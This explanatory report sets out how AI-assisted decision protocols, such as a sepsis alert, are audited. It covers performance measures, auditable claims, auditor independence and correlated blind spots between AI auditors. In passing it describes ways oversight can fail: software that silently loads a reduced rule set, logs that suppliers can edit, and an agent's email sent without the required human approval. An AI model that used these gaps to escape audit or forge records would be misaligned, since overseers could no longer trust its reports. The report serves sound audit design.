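# Independent audits and repeated re-evaluation of AI-assisted decision protocols

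## What a decision-support protocol is, and what it means to audit one

A decision-support protocol is the full procedure by which a person uses the data of a case and the output of an AI system to reach a decision. It covers the inputs, the model, the threshold at which a score counts as high, the person who reviews the result and their power to override it, and the follow-up. Hospitals use such protocols to identify patients who need urgent treatment, banks to decide on loans, employers to sort applicants, and tax offices to choose returns for inspection. In an independent audit, someone who neither built the protocol nor gains from its approval examines it against stated criteria. Because models, users and cases all change, an audit result becomes less reliable over time, and the organisation that relies on it needs to know when to evaluate the protocol again.

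### The protocol and the model inside it

The same model can do well or badly depending on the rules for using it. In *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021) asked 12 radiologists to read 427 knee MRI scans, excluded the most and the least accurate reader, and combined the judgments of the other ten with those of an image-recognition model. The model alone was right on about 82% of the scans. Under a majority rule, a radiologist and the model classified each scan separately, and a second radiologist settled any disagreement. This rule was 88% accurate, detecting 83% of the abnormal knees and correctly clearing 91% of the normal ones. Under another rule, the model classified only the scans that the radiologist had called normal, and its classification was final. This rule detected 95% of the abnormal knees but correctly cleared only 70% of the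 normal ones, and accuracy fell to 81%.

Cabitza and colleagues tried eight rules with the same model, readers and scans, and the share of abnormal knees caught ranged from 76% to 95% depending on the rule. This was a simulation in which the radiologists never saw the model's opinion, so the figures leave out any effect that seeing it would have had on their decisions.

In a working protocol, people see the output, and how they interpret it depends on its role. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that a single probability can serve as an automated rule, a second reader, a triage score or a prompt for more tests. Another review, *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, adds that the output's effect depends on who receives it, when it arrives, what action should follow and whether staff can carry out that action.

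### An example: the sepsis alert

Sepsis is organ damage caused by a dysregulated response to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In a hypothetical hospital, a model reads every patient's vital signs and laboratory results each hour and estimates the probability that sepsis is about to begin. When the score crosses a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse looks at the patient and either dismisses the alert or calls a doctor. The doctor decides whether to start antibiotics, and staff later check the records to learn whether the patient had sepsis. If the hospital lowers the threshold or sends the alert straight to the doctor, the protocol changes even though the model stays the same.

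The hospital is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network used at two emergency departments in San Diego. Its alerts go to nurses because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may not have the right chart open. Nurses chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases. If a nurse answers "no infection suspected", the system sends no further alert on that patient for eight hours, so the consequences of a wrong dismissal depend partly on a setting separate from the network. The emergency physician Kshatri (2026) writes in *From AUC to Action* that although such alerts are built as prediction models, their success depends on how well they support decisions.

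### Audit, and the activities people confuse with it

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides the general vocabulary for this kind of checking. It defines an audit as gathering relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. The requirements have to come first, because without them an auditor cannot know what information to gather. "The alert is safe" is too vague to be a useful requirement, but a protocol can fail a requirement such as "At least 70% of patients with sepsis come to a doctor's attention through the alert."

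Without agreed criteria, two parties can reach opposite conclusions about a tool from the same data. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe such a dispute over COMPAS, which American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. The newsroom ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that it was fair by another measure, the agreement between scores and actual reoffending in each group.

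Several neighbouring activities overlap with auditing, and the same people sometimes carry out more than one of them.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal assessment | The developer, or the organisation that will use the protocol | Its own list of risks and targets | From the first design onward |
| Validation | Statisticians or engineers, inside or outside the organisation | Outcomes in data kept apart from model-building | Before use, and again for a new setting |
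| Independent audit | Someone who neither built the protocol nor gains from its approval | Criteria fixed before the work starts | Before use on real cases, then again when due |
| Certification | An independent certification body | A published standard | After an examination finds conformity |
| Monitoring | Usually the organisation that runs the protocol | Limits set in advance | Continuously or at short intervals once live |
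| Assurance | A qualified party that issues a conclusion to others | The criteria behind the evidence | Whenever outsiders need to rely on the protocol |

Internal assessors have the advantage of being able to see everything, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, describes internal methods as more mature than external ones. It also warns that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. Hiring a consultant does not by itself solve this problem. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outside body that the provider controls is still "first-party". Work is "second-party" if done by someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser, and "third-party" if done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The standards differ slightly on regulators. The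 ISO/IEC vocabulary gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party, while ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists regulatory audits as third-party.

"Validation" has two meanings. ISO and IEC define it as confirmation, based on objective evidence, that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Statisticians use it to mean a test of a model's predictions. Internal validation uses test data from the same population as the data used to build the model. External validation tests the unchanged model on data from another place or period, where it may perform worse. For example, Boussina and colleagues note that a widely used commercial sepsis score from the company Epic performed substantially worse at the University of Michigan than Epic had reported.

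Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements, and it matters what is being certified. ISO/IEC 42001, Legara's example in *What boards should demand from AI*, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, so a hospital could conform to it and still run a poor sepsis alert. Accreditation is a statement about the competence of the body that does the checking. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that no organisation with UK national accreditation was yet issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

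"Assurance" is the loosest of these words. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for a broad, constructive activity that spans a system's whole life and examines both how people built it and what it does. They reserve "audit" for a narrower, more punitive check of outcomes, mostly after deployment. Legara follows accounting practice, in which assurance is the formal conclusion of an audit and gives outsiders grounds for confidence. The accounting sense seems more useful for protocols because it draws attention to who reached the conclusion and on how much evidence. Accountants distinguish "reasonable" assurance from the weaker "limited" kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for the companies that build the most capable models, grades assurance similarly. Its lowest level requires a few weeks' work with restricted access, while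 high assurance takes years of oversight with access to the system's internals.

Vadlamani and colleagues also place auditing mainly after deployment, arguing that many consequential behaviours emerge only then. They are probably right about those behaviours, but the ISO/IEC definition doesn't tie an audit to a date, and a hospital that waits until after deployment for its first audit is testing the system on its first patients. Monitoring can detect problems that emerge later. The San Diego team checked COMPOSER's performance every two weeks and tracked its input data for signs of drift, meaning change over time that alters how a system performs.

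### What "before deployment" covers

At the earliest stage a protocol exists only as a design. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the supporting evidence and a confidence level before seeing a language model's output. This step is meant to make them rely less on the model, but it could instead entrench their own initial mistakes, and the paper leaves open which will happen. An auditor can check at this stage whether the steps are clear and whether the software hides the model's output as intended, but there is no evidence yet about the quality of the decisions.

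Tests on past records come next, often followed by a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. COMPOSER went through a similar stage: a team of physicians reviewed its output in real time, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. The last stage is a limited live start, in one department or for a fixed period. Duke University Hospital ran its Sepsis Watch system as a six-month pilot, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

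Each stage of evaluation tests something different. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, sets out a sequence that runs from technical evaluation through external validation and a workflow study to a study of whether patients benefit. A limited live pilot is hard to classify, because managers may still call the protocol "pre-deployment" when it is already affecting real people. It seems sensible to audit the protocol before the pilot and clear it for the pilot only. The pilot itself has to show how nurses respond to real alerts on a busy night.

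### The basic measures, with numbers

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that fire for patients who have sepsis. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, stress that sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, whereas positive predictive value starts from the alert. At the bedside, the nurse can see the alert, but nobody knows yet whether the patient has sepsis.

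Suppose the invented hospital runs its alert on 10,000 patients, of whom 7% have sepsis, and that sensitivity is 80% and specificity 90%.

- Of the 700 patients with sepsis, the alert fires for 560 and misses 140.
- Of the 9,300 without sepsis, it fires for 10%, or 930.
- That makes 1,490 alerts, of which 560 are right: 560 / 1,490, or about 38%.

Most alerts are false even though the model classifies 90% of healthy patients correctly, because healthy patients far outnumber those with the condition. The share of patients who have the condition, called the base rate, therefore matters as much as the model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a community hospital with 339 sepsis cases in 10,792 hospitalisations, about 3%. At a base rate of 3%, the same sensitivity and specificity give 240 true alerts and 970 false ones, so only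 about 20% of alerts are correct.

Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis but produces more false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues argue that where to set it is a medical choice rather than a statistical one, because acting at a probability of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* notes that the choice also depends on the available staff and beds.

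AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. A model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms. COMPOSER's AUROC was about 0.94 in emergency departments, but at the threshold that gave 80% sensitivity, only about one alert in five was correct.

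AUROC is also blind to whether the probabilities are true. Divide every score by 100 and the ranking, and so the AUROC, stays the same. Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is calibration, and two numbers summarise it. Both come from fitting the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means that the model's predictions are too low on average. The calibration slope is the value of b when both are free. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

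Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. Its AUROC of 0.91 and calibration slope of 0.93 were both good, but its calibration intercept was 0.81, which means it underestimated the odds of malignancy by a factor of about 2.2. If that error were the same across the range, a predicted risk of 10% would really be about 20%. Surgeons who had agreed to act at 10% would in effect be acting at 20%, without having chosen that trade-off. Even a model with good ranking and good calibration may not be worth using, because neither measure accounts for the harm that mistakes cause.

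These figures all describe the model, but the protocol also includes the nurse. If the nurse passes on 90% of the true alerts and half of the false ones, the doctor hears about 504 patients with sepsis and 465 without. That makes 52% of the calls correct, up from 38% for the model alone. But the alerts bring only 504 of the 700 patients with sepsis, or 72%, to the doctor's attention, which just meets the 70% requirement suggested earlier. If the nurse passed on 85% of the true alerts, the figure would be 68% and the protocol would miss the requirement, even though the model was just as sensitive.

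An auditor of the sepsis alert therefore has to decide what to examine, because the model's scores can look fine while the protocol fails. The hospital needs to know when to repeat the audit, since the base rate, the staff and the software will change. Patients don't see any of this, but they have a stake in what a passed audit proves.

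## What an audit examines

Before testing anything, the auditor of the sepsis alert has to write down what the result will cover. This is the evaluation boundary: the version, use, users, setting and population to which a finding applies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose rules for licensed bodies that would audit AI systems. They would have each audit record specify:

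- the system or service, with its version, components and important integrations;
- its purpose, permitted uses, excluded uses and operating environment;
- the users, the operators, the people it may affect, and who has authority to decide;
- the data, outputs, outside tools and other systems that materially influence the results;
- the controls and human oversight that the finding covers;
- whatever the auditor left out, and how that limits the conclusion.

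Kalkar and colleagues attach findings to a particular service or decision process, never to a developer or a brand. A finding about adults in the emergency department would therefore not apply to the surgical wards, and a new version of the model would need a fresh review. They point out that one model might both screen job applicants and draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent audit.

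### From claims to a retest

Next, the auditor turns the organisation's assurances into checkable claims. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

Zhao's example, made up for teaching, is a firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao narrows this to a claim that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the exact file beforehand, as version 3 of a named policy requires. An auditor can check this claim against three records: the agent's own log, the approval server's log, and the mail gateway's delivery log. For one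 email, all three agree. For another, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" in the chat window and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the approval server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that single email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant email, and each email has to conform. This rule suits claims about "every" action, but the sepsis alert's 70% requirement allows some misses, so it needs a statistical rule.

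The auditor then records a plan before testing begins. Kalkar and colleagues want the plan to include the question, the system version, the intended use, the affected populations, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The auditor must document and justify any later change, and the report must separate planned tests from exploratory ones. Without such a plan, an auditor who tried enough thresholds and patient groups could find a combination for which the system passed.

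Kim and colleagues interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and they collect data, code, models and documentation. They piloted their method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm, with four interviews, and on a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, with seven. Staff turnover had left gaps in both places, and three successive teams had worked on the housing tool. In such cases, records made at the time are probably a better guide than recollections. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. It suggests that interviews can uncover problems, but the pilots collected no data on the systems' outcomes, so they can't show whether audits of this kind lead to better decisions.

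An audit tests both the individual components and the complete system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from the US Congress's audit office, has separate assessment practices for the two. For the sepsis alert, the auditor measures both the model's sensitivity and the share of patients with sepsis who come to a doctor's attention.

Kalkar and colleagues want each conclusion in the audit report tied to its evidence and to any uncertainty, conflicting results, untested conditions and limits on access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, allows AI systems to produce evidence but requires a named person to issue the audit opinion and to have the authority to withhold it. Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the EU's data protection board in 2023, calls for an internal report with remedies,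 a public report that proposes when and how to audit again, and periodic follow-ups.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much the auditor should help with repairs. Galdon Clavell expects auditors to propose solutions and monitor them. Kalkar and colleagues have the auditor describe the problem and the evidence that would show it was fixed. This seems safer, because an auditor who designed the repair would later be judging their own work. The organisation can then correct the problem or dispute the finding with reasons, and unresolved disputes stay visible in the record. After a correction, the auditor retests the failed item and checks whether the repair broke anything related.

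### Why "insufficient evidence" must be a possible verdict

Kalkar and colleagues want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to count as a valid audit outcome. If auditors could only pass or fail a protocol, passing an organisation that didn't hand over its records would reward it for withholding them, while failing it would assert a defect that nobody had shown. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithmic system. It failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data, and this impeded later audits.

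In Zhao, an auditor can judge a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and must name the missing record if the verdict is "undecidable". In the email example, the firm lost an hour of the approval server's log while moving its storage, so nobody can now establish whether a person had approved one email sent in that hour. The first of Kim and colleagues' overall grades is likewise "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is separate from their grade for failing basic expectations.

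An auditor can also have complete records but too few cases to reach a conclusion. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, labels inconclusive results either "audit incomplete" or "statistical uncertainty", so auditors know whether they need more records or more cases.

The invented hospital shows how much the second problem can matter. The 72% of patients with sepsis whom its nurses brought to a doctor's attention just met the 70% requirement, but that figure rests on only 700 patients. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a share p among n patients is

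p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.72 and n = 700, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 75%, so the true rate could plausibly be below 70%. If the observed rate stayed at 72%, the hospital would need about 1,940 patients with sepsis to put the whole interval above 70%, or nearly 28,000 patients in all at a base rate of 7%.

A small hospital might never see that many, but it could pool its data with other hospitals or argue openly for a lower requirement. It shouldn't treat "insufficient evidence" as a pass. If the protocol isn't yet in use, it is sensible to keep it out of real decisions or limit it to a pilot that can collect the missing evidence.

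### The parts of a protocol, one by one

The auditor examines intended use by asking which decision the output is meant to inform, who may use it and where it should not be used at all. Answering these questions requires both reading the written purpose and watching people work. A typical failure is a tool that its users never needed. In one of Kim and colleagues' pilots, the builders had not adequately consulted the people whose daily work the tool was meant to support. Those people received it poorly in testing, and it never went into use. Galdon Clavell concedes that because an audit starts from an existing system, it doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Auditors therefore have good reason to begin while the protocol is still being designed.

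An audit examines whether the input data are accurate, complete and recent enough for the decision. The auditor can check whether a sample of entries matches reality, and can compare the time of each measurement with the time of the score, because a sepsis score based on yesterday's blood test may look the same on the screen as one based on this morning's.

A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is an extreme case of what stale inputs can do. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts differ slightly. The site had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017 and that an American analyst noted changes in 2019. The analyst's note went into a system that was not connected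 to the main targeting database. Press reports, which rely largely on unnamed officials, blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, particularly Maven, the Palantir software that helped staff process targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the reports are right, a test of whether Maven processed its inputs correctly might have found nothing wrong. An auditor would have had to trace a correction from the analyst who made it to the database that planners used.

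The model and version listed in the documents may differ from the ones running. *Who Audits Whom* requires auditors to examine the configuration in force at run time, including the rules and safeguards the system actually loaded. It warns of a software package that keeps its name and version number but silently loads a reduced set of rules. Useful evidence includes identifiers stored with each output, which the auditor can match against the approved version.

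The auditor also checks that someone chose the threshold, and asks who did so and which harms they weighed. Suppose that a lower threshold raises the sepsis alert's sensitivity from 80% to 90% but cuts its specificity from 90% to 80%. Among the 10,000 patients, the alert then catches 70 more with sepsis and produces 930 more false alarms, about 13 for each extra patient caught. The best evidence is a dated decision by clinicians who had seen such counts. A common failure is a supplier's default setting that nobody at the hospital reconsidered.

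The auditor needs to see the live screen and ask users what they think it means. Officials told reporters that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence. A nurse could make a similar mistake by taking the absence of an alert to mean "no sepsis" when the laboratory feed had failed. Showing the age of the data and a warning when some are missing may be enough to prevent such mistakes.

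The human reviewer needs enough time, the competence to judge the output and the power to refuse it. A policy that requires review is weak evidence of any of these. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of an AI tool's output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. Rotas, training records and timed observation are better evidence. If each of the 1,490 sepsis alerts per 10,000 patients takes ten minutes to check, the hospital needs about 248 hours of nursing time to check them all. If the rota has no room for that, the checks will get shorter. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a Bloomberg report that, before the Iran campaign, Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours of staff time to minutes.

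An audit of override and escalation examines what happens after a reviewer disagrees with the system or a colleague fails to respond. The auditor can count dismissals and their stated reasons, time the doctors' replies and place test calls at night. The auditor should separately test any setting that silences the alert after a dismissal, such as COMPOSER's eight-hour pause, by counting the patients who developed sepsis during the pause. A very low override rate may mean that the alerts are good or that nurses have stopped questioning them, so the auditor has to look at individual cases.

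The most common mistake with logging is to assume that an unaltered log is complete. Zhao stresses that digital signatures can protect existing entries but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. The hospital's auditor should therefore compare the alert log with a record from another source, such as the paging system, and look for entries missing from either. Even complete logs can show only that a nurse pressed "dismiss", not what the nurse had understood.

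Results by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides. Galdon Clavell suggests starting with two simple measures, the difference between two groups' rates and their ratio. If the alert fires for 82% of patients with sepsis in one group and 70% in another, the difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is about 0.85. With only 35 sepsis patients in a group, a sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so an auditor who finds "no significant difference" may have too few patients to detect one. The records can also be biased. If doctors often miss sepsis in one group, the audit won't count the model's failures to detect those cases.

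People affected by a decision need a way to challenge it. Galdon Clavell asks whether they can request human intervention or contest the result, and whether the organisation keeps figures on redress. An auditor can follow a sample of appeals and see how many changed the decision. An appeal achieves little if the second reviewer gets the same score and the same faulty record. This safeguard matters more for a refused loan than for sepsis, where the harm may come before any appeal. In hospitals, the nearest equivalent is the right of patients and families to call a doctor whatever the score.

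Finally, staff must be able to stop the system or return to an earlier version. An auditor should ask for a drill, preferably at night, because a written shutdown procedure may depend on a manager who is unavailable then. The drill should continue after the shutdown, because if nurses no longer practise the screening routine that the alert replaced, turning the alert off could leave patients worse off than before.

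### A one-page plan for the sepsis alert

The plan below is for the invented hospital, and all its figures are invented too. It addresses whether the emergency department may begin a six-month pilot covering about 28,000 patients.

| Boundary | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 2.3, threshold 0.15, alert screen 1.4, nurse instructions dated 1 March |
| Permitted use | Prompting a nurse to assess an adult for sepsis |
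| Excluded uses | Children; intensive care; any use of a low score to withhold treatment |
| Setting and users | One emergency department, day and night; 60 nurses, who may dismiss an alert, and 25 doctors, who decide on treatment |
| Inputs | Vital signs and laboratory results from the hospital's record system |
| Oversight covered | Nurse review, escalation to a second doctor, emergency shutdown |
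| Not examined | The supplier's training data; security against attack |

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The alert fires for at least 75% of patients with sepsis | Silent trial on 10,000 patients; doctors who cannot see the scores decide from the records who had sepsis |
| 2. At least 98% of scores use vital signs less than two hours old | Time stamps from bedside monitors, compared with the score log |
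| 3. Every score in the trial comes from the version and threshold above | Identifiers stored with each score, compared with the approved configuration |
| 4. Nurses pass on at least 85% of true alerts within 15 minutes | Exercise with 300 past sepsis cases, during ordinary shifts |
| 5. In no listed patient group is sensitivity more than 10 points below the average | Silent trial, by age, sex, ethnicity and first language |
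| 6. Night staff can switch off the alert within ten minutes and resume manual screening | Unannounced drill |
| 7. At least 70% of patients with sepsis come to a doctor's attention through the alert | The pilot itself |

For claims 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, the evidence supports the claim if the whole 95% interval meets the limit and contradicts it if the whole interval misses. If the interval crosses the limit, the evidence is insufficient. A single authenticated exception contradicts claim 3, and a single failed drill contradicts claim 6. The hospital has 20 working days to respond to the findings. The auditor then retests any failed claim and any others the repair might affect.

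Support for claims 1 and 4 doesn't settle claim 7. If the alert fires for 560 of 700 patients with sepsis and nurses pass on 270 of the 300 exercise cases, both claims have support. Yet a protocol that only just met both claims would bring 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of patients with sepsis to a doctor's attention. Only the pilot can show how nurses respond to real alerts, so the verdict on claim 7 has to be "insufficient evidence" until the pilot is done.

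## Who audits: independence, payment and access

The plan for the sepsis alert doesn't specify who will carry it out. The hospital could hire an outside consultancy that has never worked for the alert's supplier, but the consultancy might still depend on the people it examines. If the department that wants the alert chooses and pays the consultancy, the consultancy may lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. If it checks the alert with the same AI model that the alert uses, its check will tend to repeat the alert's mistakes. And if it works from logs that the supplier can edit, it sees only what the supplier left in them.

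### When the audited firm picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

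Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

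The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new arrangement with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later.
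- **Accuracy bonus.** From the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that had stayed under the old system, without warning their auditors. Those plants' auditors had reported 93% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had also reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% in the back-checks.

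The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

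The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four researchers' own research network. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits rose by under three percentage points, which could be chance. The average fall also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

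The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would have a reason to be known as lenient even with back-checks. Higher pay without back-checks would leave room for side payments. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match.

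### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries, but the underlying conflict of interest seems general. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. It is less clear that Gujarat's remedy would work as well for AI.

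Back-checks were possible because the dust in a chimney can be measured. Parts of the sepsis audit can be checked in a similar way. A second team of doctors could re-read a random fifth of the patient records from the silent trial, and the hospital could count how often the two teams disagreed about who had sepsis. But no instrument measures whether nurses have enough training to overrule the alert, and two honest auditors might reach different conclusions about it.

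Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 certified firms worked in the first year. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies.

Finally, plants had reason to fear a truthful report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them. A truthful report on a sepsis alert will achieve little if nobody who reads it can keep the alert switched off. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects what the auditor reports, but we can infer little from it about how large the effect would be for AI.

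### Why two checkers can miss the same fault

An auditor with no financial tie to the supplier can still make the same mistakes as the supplier's product. Suppose the hospital's alert uses a language model to find signs of infection in doctors' notes, and the auditor uses the same model to decide from those notes which patients had sepsis. If the model misreads a note about an elderly patient's sudden confusion, the alert doesn't go off and the auditor records that the patient didn't have sepsis, so the audit counts the missed case as a correct result.

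In *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, a protocol for national statistical offices, Tam (2026) warns that the same error can enter both a method and its check and cancel out, so that the check misses it. Tam ranks a fresh session of the same AI system as the weakest check, because it can catch careless slips but not mistakes that the model makes consistently. A model from another provider or family is better, and is the minimum that the protocol accepts from an auditor. The most reliable checks don't depend on AI, such as a review by a person who had no part in the development or a test on real data with a known answer.

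The effect of shared blind spots can be calculated. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a fault that the audited system misses with probability pA and the auditor misses with probability pB. If r is the correlation between the two misses, then

P(both miss) = pA pB + r √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the result for two independent checkers. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If both miss rates are 0.2, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16r. For 1,000 faults, of which the system misses 200, it gives:

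| Correlation r | P(both miss) | Faults the auditor catches, out of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

The auditor has a miss rate of 20% in all three rows. At r = 1, the auditor misses exactly the cases the system misses, so the audit catches none of them.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If every pair among n auditors has correlation r, together they are worth

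n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Five auditors at r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, and no number of them can count as more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were grading text, so the figure is only a rough guide to audits.

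This effective number measures how much the average of several opinions varies by chance. It doesn't show whether there are faults that every auditor of the same kind would miss. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, such faults could make up as much as 4.6% of all faults, or there could be none. Data on pairs of auditors fit both possibilities, so finding out would require planting known faults and testing at least three auditors on each.

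### Grading independence

Professional codes generally treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards and hosting | The system, which writes its own account |
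| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or the provider, who keep the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited organisation hires and pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before signing them |
| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

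If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the auditor can score no more than 1 on the middle scale.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scale grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call the weakest-link rule. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved pass need only succeed on one scale. An auditor with a strong mandate and its own AI tools can still reach the wrong conclusion from a doctored log. A regulator's own auditor would get an overall grade of 0 if it used the audited model to assess the system's own account of its actions.

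Under this rule, the invented hospital's audit earns a 1, which its managers might not expect. The audit earns a 2 for control because the hospital hires and pays a consultancy to do it. The middle grade is high because the doctors who decide from the records who had sepsis share no AI with the alert, although both would miss a blood result that never reached the record system. But the evidence that every score came from the approved version depends on identifiers that the supplier's software writes and the supplier stores, so it earns a 1, and the whole audit does too. The grade would be the same if a regulator appointed the auditor. The hospital could raise it to 2 by having the software sign each log entry and lodging a daily digital fingerprint of the log with an outside party, so that any later edit could be detected.

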